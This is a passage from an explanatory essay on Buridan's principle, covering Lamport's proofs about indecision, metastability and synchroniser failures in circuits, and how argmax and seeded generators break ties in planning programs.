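2. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
3. Fix any time t. Assume that A_t(x) varies continuously with x, so that a small enough change in the start makes as small a change as we like in the position at time t.
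4. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes two values also takes every value between them. So A_t(x) = ½ for some x.
5. An ass that started at that x is halfway between the bales at time t and has reached neither.
6. By continuity, asses that started close enough to that x have not reached a bale either. So the starting positions that fail form a range with some width.

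The time t could be a minute or a year, and in particular it could be longer than an ass can live without food.

In a simple model, the bales are 10 metres apart, and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute because the nearer bale smells stronger.

| Starting distance from the midpoint | Time to reach a bale |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.3 minutes |
| 1 centimetre | 9.0 minutes |
| 1 millimetre | 12.3 minutes |
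| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 22.3 minutes |
| Exactly 0 | Never |

Starting the ass ten times closer to the midpoint adds only about 3.3 minutes to its wait. To wait a week, it would have to start far closer to the midpoint than the width of an atom. Lamport similarly explains that we don't see dead asses in real fields because the fatal range, though it exists, is so narrow that nobody could put an ass in it even by trying.

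### The proof for the driver

A few seconds of indecision can be fatal at a railway crossing. In Lamport's example, a driver stops at the entrance to a crossing without gates and goes on when it is safe. Here x is the time at which the car reaches the stop sign, and A_0(x) is the car's position at time 0, when the train reaches the crossing.

1. A driver who arrives an hour before the train crosses long before it comes, so at time 0 her car is on the far side.
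2. A driver who arrives just after time 0 waits for the train to pass, so at time 0 her car is on the near side.
3. If everything else about the day stays the same, the car's position at time 0 varies continuously with its time of arrival.
4. So for some arrival time in between, the car is in the middle of the track at time 0.
5. The track has some width, so there is a range of arrival times for which the train hits the car.

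This is obvious for a driver who never looks. Suppose she sets off as soon as she has stopped, and is on the track from 2 to 4 seconds later. The train will hit her if she stops between 2 and 4 seconds before it reaches the crossing. Looking out for the train makes this window much shorter, and the proof shows only that it can't be reduced to zero.

A driver in the window would probably start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch between the brake and the accelerator several times. A gate would help, but it could come down on the roof of a hesitating car and slow it down in the train's path. Lamport doesn't know whether anyone has died this way. When a driver is killed, investigators naturally assume that she didn't see the train or misjudged its speed, and they are unlikely to consider a cause they have never heard of.

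### Deciding late and never deciding

The proof shows that for every deadline, there is some starting position from which the ass misses it. In the doubling model, an ass that starts at the exact midpoint never moves, so it misses every deadline. But continuity alone doesn't imply that there is a single starting position from which the ass misses every deadline.

Suppose an ass walks to the left bale and eats whenever it starts at the midpoint or to the left of it. If it starts slightly to the right, it walks almost all the way to the left bale, waits there, then turns round and goes to the right one. The nearer it starts to the midpoint, the closer it gets to the left bale and the longer it waits. Its position at any fixed time can still vary continuously with its starting position. This ass always eats eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

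The stronger claim requires a further assumption, such as that an ass that comes close enough to a bale always eats from it. Then if one starting position leads to the left bale, so do all those near enough to it, and the same is true of the right bale. A continuous line can't be divided into two sets of this kind with no point left over, so at least one starting position leads to neither bale.

The weaker claim matters more to the driver because a range of arrival times can have a positive probability, however small, while a single arrival time at which the driver never decides may have a probability of zero.

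### A tree in the middle of the road

Now suppose that the driver is heading north towards a tree in the middle of the road and can pass it on either side. If she keeps up her speed, she has a deadline for choosing a side, and from some starting positions she will hit the tree. Lamport shows that she need never hit it if she can brake. The more directly she is heading for the tree, the more she slows down, and she stops completely if she would otherwise hit it. She could then in principle stay there for ever, like the ass, but this is much less likely than hitting the tree would have been if she had kept up her speed.

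Braking doesn't save every driver at the crossing, because the car can only move along a single line. As we vary the arrival time, the car's position at time 0 changes continuously from the far side of the track to the near side, so for some arrival times the car is on the track. On the road with the tree, the car can move in two dimensions. Cars that started far to the left or right are already past the tree, cars that started in the middle are waiting in front of it, and the line through all their positions bends around the tree without touching it. The driver can wait safely while undecided, but is no longer guaranteed to pass the tree by a deadline.

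Two people who meet in a corridor are in the same situation as the car and the tree. They can always stop before they collide, but there is no limit on how long they may take to get past each other.

*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses topology, the mathematics of shapes under continuous change, to work out when a program that learns to steer can get a vehicle around an obstacle with a continuous rule. When no continuous rule works, the program needs a rule that jumps from "left" to "right" at some position. A program can compute such a jump, but a real vehicle must still measure which side of that position it is on, and this is another discrete decision about a continuous input.

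### The general form

In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, written in 1976, Lamport and Palais (2017) proved the principle for devices in general. Their example is an arbiter with two input wires, a and b, each of which carries one pulse at some time between 0 and 1. The arbiter should produce a positive pulse if a's pulse came first and a negative pulse if b's came first. If the pulses arrive too close together to tell which came first, either output is acceptable, but nothing in between is.

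The proof has three parts:

1. The device turns inputs into outputs continuously.
2. The set of possible inputs is *connected*, which means that we can get from any input to any other by gradual changes without leaving the set. Here we just slide the arrival times.
3. The set of outputs in which the device has decided by some fixed time r is not connected, because there is no gradual route from a positive pulse to a negative one.

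A continuous device can't turn a connected set of inputs into a disconnected set of outputs, so for some inputs it won't have decided by time r.

Engineers found this hard to accept. A flip-flop, the basic circuit for storing one bit, always settles into one of two stable states, so they thought continuity didn't apply to it. Lamport and Palais agree that the final state jumps as the input varies. But they apply continuity to the whole history of the output, and count two histories as close if they stay close for a long time, whatever happens afterwards. A history with an extremely late pulse is therefore close to one with no pulse.

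This lets us move gradually from the positive pulse to the negative one by postponing the positive pulse from time 1 to time 2, then 10, then 1,000, until it never comes, and then bringing the negative pulse back from the distant future. Requiring the device to answer by time 100 would break this route. The route also passes through an output with no pulse. Since their arbiter can produce only clean pulses or nothing, it must have some input for which it never answers, as in the stronger claim about the ass.

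Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, objects that many published proofs take the first part for granted. An arbiter is supposed to behave discretely, so someone has to prove that its discrete behaviour doesn't bring in any jumps. He does this for deterministic devices that obey ordinary differential equations and have *finite gain*, meaning that they can amplify small differences only at a limited rate. Leaving out some constants, the argument runs as follows:

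1. As one signal goes from clearly first to clearly second, the arbiter's answer must change somewhere. So there are two inputs that differ by as little as we like, say δ, and lead to opposite answers.
2. After time t, finite gain allows this difference to have grown to at most δ × e^(Lt), where L depends on the device.
3. Opposite answers differ by some fixed amount D, so δ × e^(Lt) must be at least D.
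4. Therefore t must be at least (1/L) × ln(D/δ).

Since δ can be as small as we like, no fixed t is long enough. Branicky also designs an idealised device that separates two signals ε seconds apart in a time that grows only as ln(1/ε), and shows that no device of this kind can do better in general. The ass's delay in the doubling model also grows logarithmically as its starting point nears the midpoint, so starting ten times closer added only a few minutes.

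### Attempts to escape

A default rule, such as stopping whenever one can't decide whether it is safe to cross, fails for the same reason as the ass's rule of going left at the midpoint. Most people who hear of the principle propose such a rule, and Branicky's proof covers it explicitly. Adding a third answer, such as "I don't know" or "flip a coin", doesn't make the set of answers connected, because the driver now has to tell "doubtful" from both "safe" and "unsafe".

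A timer has the same problem. Suppose the ass must go left if it hasn't decided after ten minutes. When the time is up, it may be drifting slowly to the right, and something has to settle whether that counts as a decision.

Lamport noticed a similar mistake in 2008, when a writer in the *New York Times* proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid fights over the exact count. If the rule applied to margins of up to 100 votes, the lawyers would instead fight over whether the margin was 100 or 101. Lamport acknowledges that this isn't strictly a case of Buridan's principle, because votes are whole numbers.

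Random noise doesn't seem to guarantee a decision by the deadline either. Tiny vibrations will knock a ball off a knife edge if someone tries to balance it there, but Lamport argues that if the ball's position was random to begin with, the vibrations are as likely to keep it up as to make it fall. Lamport and Palais treat noise as one more input that nobody can predict. It stops a malicious experimenter from starving the ass on purpose, but the ass can still starve by accident. Their view seems right, though noise changes which asses are at risk. Without it, only an ass in the fatal range misses the deadline. With noise of the kind in the accumulator model of picking, an ass could miss it from any position between the bales, usually with a tiny probability.

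Quantum mechanics seems to offer a real discontinuity. A measurement of an electron's spin along some axis gives either "up" or "down", with nothing in between. Lamport imagines an arbiter that uses this to read an interrupt flag, the signal by which an outside device asks a computer for attention:

1. The flag controls the direction of a magnet, which sets the spin of an electron passing through it.
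2. A second device accelerates the electron to the right.
3. Another magnet deflects the electron up or down according to its spin, as in the Stern–Gerlach apparatus that physicists use to measure spin.
4. One of two detectors catches the electron, and the computer reads a 0 or a 1.

If the flag is changing while the electron passes, nobody can predict the spin, but either answer will do. To get an answer by a deadline, however, the experimenter must start the electron within a limited region, and by the uncertainty principle its speed then has no upper limit. So there is some probability that it will fly past the last magnet too fast to be deflected much, and pass between the detectors. Real devices of this kind produce a smooth distribution of positions with two peaks, and some electrons land between the peaks. Widening the detectors until they touched would only move the problem to the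 boundary between them.

Lamport admits he has no general argument that quantum measurement can't get round the principle, but he reports that a later analysis of the apparatus agrees with his. Some physicists have found a similar delay in models of measurement. *Understanding quantum measurement from the solution of dynamical models* (2011) describes a "Buridan's ass effect" in a magnet that must settle in one of two directions to record a result. If nothing pushes the magnet enough either way, it can linger in between, and the delay grows without limit as the magnet gets larger. According to *Phase transitions and quantum measurements*, a large magnet records its result in a finite time only if this effect doesn't occur.

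Deciding in advance works because it removes the decision. A driver who always waits for the next train will never be caught on the track in front of it. But no driver will wait an hour for a train, and a rule of always passing trees on the right is useless when the tree stands at the right-hand edge of the road. Once a rule has sensible exceptions, the driver has to decide whether a case is one of them.

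One can also allow options in between. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. Lamport gives an example in which having a continuous range of options isn't enough. An aeroplane that has to get past a balloon can pass it on any side, including above or below, so its options form a continuous ring. Suppose that the aeroplane can't stop, and that if it starts far enough out in any direction, it passes the balloon on that side.

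Planes that start on the edge of a large rectangle around the line to the balloon pass the balloon on all sides, so their paths make a closed loop around it. If we gradually shrink the rectangle to a point, the loop also shrinks gradually to a point, so at some stage it must cross the balloon. Some starting positions therefore lead to a collision, even though the pilot never has to make a discrete decision.

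The remaining option is to give up the deadline, as the driver did in front of the tree. Mendler and Stroup, in *Newtonian arbiters cannot be proven correct*, show that this doesn't make an arbiter perfect either. Their arbiter controls access to something that only one processor may use at a time, and it has no time limit. They prove that if the arbiter is continuous and always eventually grants one of the competing requests, then in some cases it will grant both. An arbiter with unlimited time must therefore break some other part of its specification, for example by never granting either request in some cases.

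### Testing the assumption of continuity

The principle depends on the assumption that physical systems are continuous. *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems* proves that nobody can build an arbiter from differential equations with finite gain, but that four kinds of model that also allow instantaneous jumps can include one. So the principle isn't a truth of logic, because a world with a perfect switch would also have perfect arbiters.

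There are good reasons to think our world has no perfect switch. For systems that obey ordinary differential equations, known theorems guarantee continuity under fairly mild conditions. Lamport knows of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe things like waves and heat, but he points out that physicists usually require a meaningful theory to be continuous in this sense. He suggests that Buridan's principle may itself be a fundamental law of nature, like the second law of thermodynamics. This conjecture goes well beyond what the proofs establish.

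No experiment could confirm the principle in its exact form, because an arbiter that failed to decide within a week might still always decide within a year. Lamport compares this with Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. Measurements have limited precision, so they can't show that an orbit is exactly an ellipse, but the law still predicts roughly where the planet will be. Buridan's principle likewise predicts that decisions will occasionally take much longer than usual. If an arbiter normally decides within a microsecond, a cleverly designed test circuit can find inputs that make it hang for milliseconds, at least a thousand times longer.

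Lamport and Palais note that we can use an approximate theory of a device to conclude that it must sometimes be very slow, but not to determine whether its delays are really unbounded. The principle also doesn't predict how often long delays will occur, which depends on the mechanism and on how the inputs are distributed. Engineers can make failures extremely rare by allowing a circuit slightly more time.

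### Reviewers, editors and psychologists

Lamport wanted scientists outside computing to know about the problem, so in 1984 he sent his paper to *Science*. One reviewer thought it was of major philosophical importance, while another suspected "an elaborate joke", and the journal rejected it. An editor at *Nature* then raised several rounds of objections, which Lamport answered. When a second editor took over and repeated essentially the first objections, Lamport gave up. *Foundations of Physics* published the paper in 2012, after a reader suggested sending it there.

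Engineers had not welcomed work on the problem either. *IEEE Transactions on Computers* rejected a paper by Lamport and Palais in 1976 because, according to Lamport, the reviewers couldn't understand the mathematics. Charles Molnar, one of the first people to study the problem in circuits, recalled a reviewer who argued that the problem couldn't exist, because every expert would know about a problem that important and the reviewer, an expert, had never heard of it.

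Lamport also looked for the problem in psychology and found a paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula for the decision time went to infinity as the alternatives became equal, and it fitted the data perfectly. But the psychologist then drew a finite curve through the data and never mentioned the difference. Lamport takes this as a sign that psychologists had missed the phenomenon.

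They may well have, but a finite curve isn't necessarily a mistake if it shows average times, which stay finite in the noisy accumulator model too. It would be wrong, though, to treat the average as a guarantee.

### Blame for not deciding in time

At least one philosopher has argued from Buridan's principle that it is never certain that a person will decide in time. Driving, walking and listening all involve discrete decisions about continuous inputs in a limited time, so the proof should apply to people as well as circuits. On this view, the principle also matters for blame, because it affects responsibility for omissions and actions differently.

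Suppose a lifeguard sees two swimmers in trouble, equally far away in opposite directions. She starts towards one, turns back towards the other, and is still on the beach when it is too late to save either. We would normally blame her, since she had an excellent reason to go to one of them and none to stay where she was. But if her indecision was of the kind that nobody can be sure of avoiding, she may be no more to blame than if she had got cramp.

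The first part of the argument is fairly convincing if brains are continuous in the relevant sense, but it establishes very little. There is also always some chance that the lifeguard will faint, but we would excuse her for fainting only if she actually did. Likewise, the principle can excuse her only if there is some evidence that this kind of indecision actually delayed her. Someone watching from the pier can't tell whether she was evenly balanced between the swimmers or just frightened, and she may not know herself.

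Whether we blame someone who gets stuck also depends on the options. The mechanism that makes a choice can be evenly balanced even when the reasons are not. A man who hesitates between saving a drowning child and keeping his shoes dry could get stuck in the same way as the lifeguard, but we would blame him for being so close to indifferent in the first place.

People can often prepare for such decisions too. Two lifeguards can agree in the morning who will cover which side of the beach. If they had all summer to agree and never did, we can blame them for that instead. They could in principle have been stuck on that decision too, but being stuck for a whole summer is vastly less likely than being stuck for thirty seconds.

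Indecision probably excuses some actions as well as failures to act. The driver at the crossing who can't make up her mind drives onto the track and stops there, which is the one thing she had no reason to do.

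## A circuit reading an unsynchronised signal: how long indecision lasts

Lamport's problem can arise two million times a second in a circuit that reads an outside signal, though a driver may never encounter it at a railway crossing. Engineers therefore need to know how long indecision lasts and how often the circuit will miss its deadline.

### How a flip-flop stores a bit

The circuit that has to decide is usually a flip-flop. Its core is two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. If the voltage at point A in the loop is high, the first inverter makes the voltage at point B low, and the second inverter then keeps A high. The loop is just as stable with A low and B high, so one state can stand for 1 and the other for 0.

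The loop also has a state in between. An inverter's output falls continuously as its input rises, so at some intermediate voltage its input and output are equal. If A and B are both at that voltage, neither inverter pushes the loop either way. Engineers call this balanced state *metastable*. The slightest disturbance will upset it, as it would a ball on top of a hill between two valleys.

A simple way to see this state, described in Molnar's *Metastability Lecture*, is to connect a gate's output to its own input so that it acts as an inverter feeding itself. The output U would then have to satisfy U = not U, and neither 0 nor 1 does. When Molnar and his colleagues tried this, some gates oscillated and others settled at a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1.

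A flip-flop reads its input at each tick of a clock, a signal that ticks at regular intervals. Until the tick, the input controls the voltages at A and B. At the tick, the flip-flop disconnects the input and closes the loop. If the input was steady, the two voltages are far apart and stay that way. If the input was changing, the loop may close when they are almost equal, which leaves the flip-flop at or near its point of balance. Either answer would then be acceptable, since the input was between 0 and 1 at the tick.

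### Two readings of one signal

A voltage between the levels for 0 and 1 is dangerous because different parts of a machine may read it differently. In an example from Lamport, 0 volts represents a 0, 5 volts represents a 1, and a wire is stuck at 2.5 volts. Some circuits may treat that voltage as a 0 and others as a 1.

Molnar ran into a similar problem in 1963 while designing the LINC, a small computer for biology laboratories. One of its instructions made the computer skip a step if an outside signal was on. The signal went straight to the flip-flops of the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, and made them count one extra. Counting from 15 to 16 in binary changes 01111 to 10000, so all five bits have to flip. If the signal changed right at the clock tick, only some of the flip-flops responded. If only the leftmost one responded, the counter would hold 11111,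 and the computer would go to instruction 31 when either 15 or 16 would have been fine.

The designers then added a *synchroniser*, a single flip-flop that reads the outside signal and passes the result to all the others one tick later, so that the counter's flip-flops would always agree. The computer still lost control occasionally, because the synchroniser had sometimes not settled on 0 or 1 when the others read it.

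Adding a second synchroniser for the same signal makes things worse, because the two can disagree. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, describes a spacecraft, identified only as J, whose power supply burned out after a year of trouble-free tests. Two synchronisers had read the same signal, and one had settled on 1 and the other on 0. Either value would have been fine if both had settled on it, but the disagreement turned on too many units at once.

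Designers can limit the error by changing how they encode numbers. In ordinary binary, counting from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, so a reading taken midway could give any number from 0 to 7. In a *Gray code*, neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. There, 3 is 010 and 4 is 110, so a midway reading gives either 3 or 4.

*Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) describes circuits designed to keep a metastable bit from spreading. Such a circuit can rely on the fact that an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, even if the other is at a middling voltage. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) summarises a theorem by the engineer Leonard Marino that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability. Keeping a metastable bit from spreading is consistent with this theorem because it involves none of those three things. In general, though, these circuits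 have to be exponentially larger than ordinary ones.

### From disbelief to measurement

In a note on his paper with Palais, Lamport recalls that people understood the problem in the 1950s and then forgot it. A 1963 textbook covered it in four pages between sections on transistors and pulse transformers. Molnar's group at Washington University in St. Louis was working on the problem by late 1965 but didn't learn of those pages until 1971.

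The group's history appears in *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), a report by the university's Computer Systems Laboratory. It reprints a 1966 memo by two members, Littlefield and Chaney, about a woman with two doorbells. She answers whichever rings first, until the milkman and the postman ring a millisecond or two apart and she can't tell whether one was first. She decides to toss a coin when in doubt, and then can't tell whether she is in doubt. The group likewise found that each clever addition to a circuit moved the problem somewhere else, a game they called "musical glitch".

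Most people who were told about the problem either didn't believe it existed or thought it had no noticeable effect. Journals rejected at least two papers on it for lack of general interest, but both were published after their authors resubmitted them in 1973. In 1966, an editor who was sure the problem didn't exist published a short note on it by the engineer Ivor Catt in the hope of starting a discussion, but nobody responded. According to Molnar, circuit designers said "Of course. So what," while system designers said it couldn't be true, because flip-flops deal only with zeros and ones.

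Photographs helped to change this. In December 1971, the group showed pictures of a misbehaving flip-flop at a meeting of US defence research contractors. This led to a workshop in April 1972, where participants presented evidence of failures in several commercial computers and in the machines that routed messages on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) included photographs that showed one type of flip-flop hovering between 0 and 1, and another swinging back and forth several times before settling.

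The laboratory also measured how long the indecision lasted. The researchers sent two pulses to a flip-flop and adjusted their relative timing by changing the length of one of the lines carrying them. A change of about a quarter of a centimetre, which shifted the timing by about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), took the flip-flop from never switching to always switching. At lengths in between, it sometimes failed to settle promptly. Counters recorded how often it had still not settled after successive equal intervals. This number fell by roughly the same proportion in each interval, until it was a hundred million times smaller.

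### The escape time

The constant proportion follows from how the loop leaves its point of balance. Let d be the difference between the voltages at A and B when the loop closes. The inverters amplify this difference, and the larger it is, the faster it grows.

1. After a time t, the difference is d × e^(t/τ). Here τ (tau) is the circuit's time constant, the time in which the difference grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.
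2. The flip-flop has decided once the difference reaches some size D.
3. Setting d × e^(t/τ) equal to D gives the escape time, t = τ × ln(D/d).

Suppose that τ is 20 picoseconds and D is a tenth of a volt.

| Starting difference | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 10 millivolts | 46 picoseconds |
| 1 millivolt | 92 picoseconds |
| 1 microvolt | 230 picoseconds |
| 1 nanovolt | 368 picoseconds |
| Exactly 0 | Never |

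Starting ten times closer to balance delays this circuit's decision by a fixed 46 picoseconds, just as it added a fixed delay for the ass whose distance from the midpoint doubled every minute.

Branicky's optimal arbiter also works this way. When someone presses one of its two buttons, a quantity x starts moving away from 0 at a steady speed. When someone presses the other button ε seconds later, x has reached ε and starts to grow exponentially until it reaches 1. Engineers can shorten this delay by making τ smaller, but it will still grow with the logarithm of 1/ε.

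Nobody knows d in advance, but we can still work out the odds of a long delay. At time t, the flip-flop is undecided only if it started closer to balance than D × e^(−t/τ). If every starting difference up to D is equally likely, the probability that it is still undecided is therefore

e^(−t/τ)

With a τ of 20 picoseconds, this is 37% after 20 picoseconds, 0.7% after 100, and about 1 in 70 billion after 500. Assuming equal likelihood is fairly safe for long delays, because they come from a range of starting differences so narrow that the likelihood can hardly vary within it.

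Ginosar advises against taking too seriously the common claim that noise eventually knocks a flip-flop out of the middle. The inverters mostly drive it out, whereas in the accumulator model of picking without drift, only noise could carry the person to a threshold. Noise can shift the flip-flop's starting difference, but, as with the ball on the knife edge, it usually has little effect on the odds of a long delay. The Computer Systems Laboratory mentions one analysis that supports this for reasonable amounts of noise, and another that found conditions where noise matters a great deal.

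Noise can have a much larger effect on which answer the flip-flop gives. Ginosar puts thermal noise between a microvolt and a millivolt. In the example above, a flip-flop that took more than 230 picoseconds must have started within a microvolt of balance. Noise could easily have determined its answer, which even a designer with a complete circuit diagram could not have predicted.

### How often a synchroniser fails

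A synchroniser fails when it becomes metastable and is still undecided when another circuit reads it. Ginosar derives the failure rate as follows:

1. The flip-flop may become metastable if its input changes within a short window of length Tw around a clock tick.
2. The clock ticks fc times a second, so these windows take up a fraction Tw × fc of the time.
3. The input changes fd times a second, at moments unrelated to the clock, so it hits a window Tw × fc × fd times a second.
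4. If the machine waits for a time S before using the answer, a fraction e^(−S/τ) of these cases are still undecided.
5. Multiplying the last two figures gives the number of failures per second, and its inverse is the mean time between failures:

e^(S/τ) / (Tw × fc × fd)

If τ and Tw are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 gigahertz (a billion ticks a second) and the input changes 100 million times a second, the flip-flop enters metastability two million times a second.

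| Waiting time S | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.25 nanoseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.5 nanoseconds | About 10 hours |
| 0.75 nanoseconds | About 300 years |
| 1 nanosecond | About 80 million years |

The usual way to allow this time is to add a second flip-flop, which reads the first one's output a clock cycle later. A change in the signal then reaches the rest of the machine after either one or two cycles, unpredictably, but the output is almost always a clean 0 or 1. If one cycle isn't enough, designers can add more flip-flops. In a harsh case that Ginosar describes, with low supply voltage and high temperature, the formula gives a failure about every two minutes with two flip-flops, every month with three and every 1,700 years with four.

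Some designers didn't allow any waiting time. The Computer Systems Laboratory examined a chip that its manufacturer sold specifically as a synchroniser, and found that it could send out clipped pulses. With a clock of 1 megahertz and 100 signals a second, it would send one about every 17 minutes. Most of these pulses would probably do no harm, but one could be strong enough for the chip to record that it had passed the signal on, yet too weak for the rest of the machine to detect. The outside device would then stop working for no apparent reason. The laboratory calculated that a synchroniser with two flip-flops, given the same signals, would have a mean time between failures of 10^187 centuries.

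These figures depend heavily on τ. *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025) simulated a well-designed synchroniser circuit and found a τ of 106 picoseconds. With this τ and nothing else in the example changed, a wait of one nanosecond gives a failure every six milliseconds, and a mean time between failures of 80 million years requires a wait of 5.3 nanoseconds. The overall failure rate also rises with the number of synchronisers. If a million chips are in use, each with 1,000 synchronisers that have a mean time between failures of 80 million years, a synchroniser will fail somewhere about once a month.

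### Arbiters that may take their time

A machine can instead wait until the flip-flop has settled, however long that takes. The 1966 memo proposed a circuit that detects when this has happened and holds everything else up until then, as if the milkman and the postman stood at their doors until the woman made up her mind. Lamport thinks this need not slow a computer down much. But most computers run on a clock that never stops, and a computer that waited for a single pulse to signal that the flip-flop had settled would hang if a faulty part lost that pulse.

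Even then the arbiter can't be perfect, as Mendler and Stroup proved. They set five requirements for an arbiter that controls two processors' access to a shared resource:

- Requests may arrive at any time.
- If requests persist, the arbiter eventually grants one of them.
- The arbiter doesn't withdraw a grant while the request lasts.
- When a request ends, so does its grant.
- The arbiter never grants two requests at once.

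It is easy to meet the first four. Two plain wires, each running from a processor's request line to its own grant line, will do it, because they grant everything. The proof that no continuous device can meet all five runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that each processor makes one request and never withdraws it. If processor 1 asks much earlier, the arbiter must grant its request, and the same goes for processor 2.
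2. If the arbiter grants processor 1's request for some pair of arrival times, then by continuity it also does so for all pairs that are close enough. The same is true of processor 2.
3. Every pair of arrival times leads to a grant for at least one processor.
4. We can slide gradually from any pair of arrival times to any other, so the pairs that lead to a grant for processor 1 must overlap with those that lead to a grant for processor 2.
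5. For a pair in the overlap, the arbiter grants both requests. It can't withdraw either grant, so eventually both processors have access at once.

Mendler and Stroup accept that real arbiters can be extremely reliable. They know of no proof, but they think it plausible that one widely copied design fails to answer only for a set of inputs with probability zero.

The five requirements don't contradict each other. Mendler and Stroup describe a discrete machine that meets them all, in which time moves in steps and a voltage has only three possible values. A proof of impossibility therefore has to assume something about how the device works, as well as what it should do. Branicky's models that allow instantaneous jumps lead to the same conclusion.

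According to *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), Anderson and Gouda proved that metastable states can last arbitrarily long even in purely discrete systems. So giving up continuity doesn't by itself make a perfect arbiter possible.

*Metastability-Containing Circuits* uses a related discrete argument to show that circuits can't avoid metastability. Every wire carries 0, 1 or M, where M means metastable. The input starts at a value for which the circuit outputs 0, and its bits change one at a time, each passing through M, until the circuit outputs 1. At some point along the way, the output can become M. This argument doesn't use continuous voltages, but it assumes that an input bit can be metastable.

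### Why stored bits are safe

Buridan's principle applies only to continuous inputs. The voltages of stored bits fall into two separate ranges, so computers can make billions of decisions by a deadline every second without violating the principle.

Suppose a stored 0 is always between 0 and 0.3 volts, a stored 1 is always between 0.7 and 1 volt, and the circuit that reads them balances at 0.5 volts. The circuit then always starts at least 0.2 volts from balance, so d can't be smaller than 0.2 volts and τ × ln(D/d) has a maximum. If D is 0.4 volts and τ is 20 picoseconds, the slowest decision takes about 14 picoseconds, and the designer can set the clock to allow for it.

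A bit passes through the gap between the ranges whenever it changes. This causes no trouble as long as one clock controls both when bits change and when circuits read them, because then no circuit reads a bit halfway through a change.

Signals from outside a computer don't follow its clock. Someone can press a key at any moment, and the voltage from a camera can fall exactly on the boundary between two levels of brightness. Unsynchronised signals can also come from another part of the same chip, since many chips have parts that run on separate clocks.

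Designers try to keep the number of risky decisions small. To pass 32 bits between circuits on different clocks, the sender can put them on 32 wires, hold them steady and raise one more signal to show that they are ready. The receiver needs to synchronise only this signal, because the bits have settled by the time it reads them. Ginosar warns against synchronising each bit separately, because some may arrive a cycle before the others, and the receiver will then read a number the sender never sent.

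*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* argues that Lamport's principle applies directly to a server deciding whether to accept a message in TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. This seems mistaken, because the hardware has already turned the message into stored bits by the time the server's program examines it. The program may be slow or contain errors, but its input is no longer continuous, so the principle gives no reason to expect its decision to take unboundedly long.

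## A planning program with two equally scored actions

A program can compare two stored scores quickly, but if they are equal, the comparison doesn't settle which action to take. Suppose a delivery robot's planner gives "left" and "right" 7 points each and "wait" 4. Some part of the code will determine whether the robot goes left or right, even if the programmer never thought about a tie.

### How argmax settles a tie

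Most planners find the action with the highest score by using an operation called *argmax*. In mathematics, argmax gives the whole set of highest-scoring options, which here is left and right. In programming libraries it usually returns a single position in a list. A simple version works like this:

1. Record the first score as the best so far, along with its position.
2. Look at the next score. If it is greater than the best so far, record it and its position instead.
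3. Repeat step 2 until the end of the list, then return the recorded position.

An equal score is not greater, so the program keeps the first of the tied options. If step 2 uses "greater than or equal to" instead, the program keeps the last one. This one-character change in the code can therefore change which way the robot goes.

In NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, *argmax* returns the position of the first maximum when there is a tie. Its documentation gives the example of the list 0, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, where *argmax* returns 1, the position of the first 5 when counting starts from 0. The documentation for *torch.argmax* in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, specifies the same rule, and so does the Array API, a standard meant to make such libraries behave consistently.

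Other libraries handle ties differently. ONNX's *ArgMax* returns the first tied position by default, but has a setting to return the last. TensorFlow's low-level *tf.raw_ops.ArgMax* doesn't guarantee which tied position it returns, and MindSpore's documentation includes a warning that on one family of chips the result may not be the first. One likely reason is that fast chips split a list among many units and combine their results, so keeping track of which tied option came first takes extra work.

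Documentation can also be wrong. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, someone using PyTorch 1.6.0 reported that argmax returned position 3, the last, for a list of four zeros, although according to the documentation it should have returned the first. Someone who replied recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. A designer who had relied on the documentation would have predicted the wrong action.

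### List order, fixed order and seeds

Taking the first option in the list makes the result depend on how the program built the list. If a programmer sorts the actions differently, the robot may start going right, even though no score has changed. A fixed order avoids this by giving every action a permanent rank, such as its place in the alphabet. The program then picks "left" over "right" however the list is sorted.

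Theorists also use fixed orders to break ties. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI systems that pursue a slightly wrong objective very competently. Their proofs require the agent to follow one policy, meaning a complete plan of behaviour, even when several are equally good. So they number all possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent takes the lowest-numbered of the best ones. If several policies lead to that distribution, it takes the lowest-numbered policy. They don't specify the numbering, because any would do. Elsewhere in the paper, for a different maximum, they say that ties can be broken in any way.

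A program can also pick at random, usually with a pseudorandom generator. A very small generator multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The robot goes left if the result is below 8 and right otherwise. Starting from a seed of 7, the generator produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10, so the robot goes left, left, right, right, right at its first five ties. A seed of 8 gives 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15, so it goes right, right, left, right, right.

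| Rule | What settles the tie | What someone must know to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | The option's position | The rule and the order of the list |
| Fixed order | The option's permanent rank | The rule and the ranking |
| Seeded random | The next number from the generator | The generator, the seed and how many numbers the program has already used |

If the robot breaks ties by a fixed order, an observer who sees one tie between left and right knows how every later one will end. If it uses a seeded generator, a few observations help very little, but the generator need not be secret or unpredictable. Many ordinary generators repeat or have patterns, so someone who sees enough of their output can work out what comes next. The tiny one above, for example, repeats after 16 numbers.

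### How rounding can hide a tie

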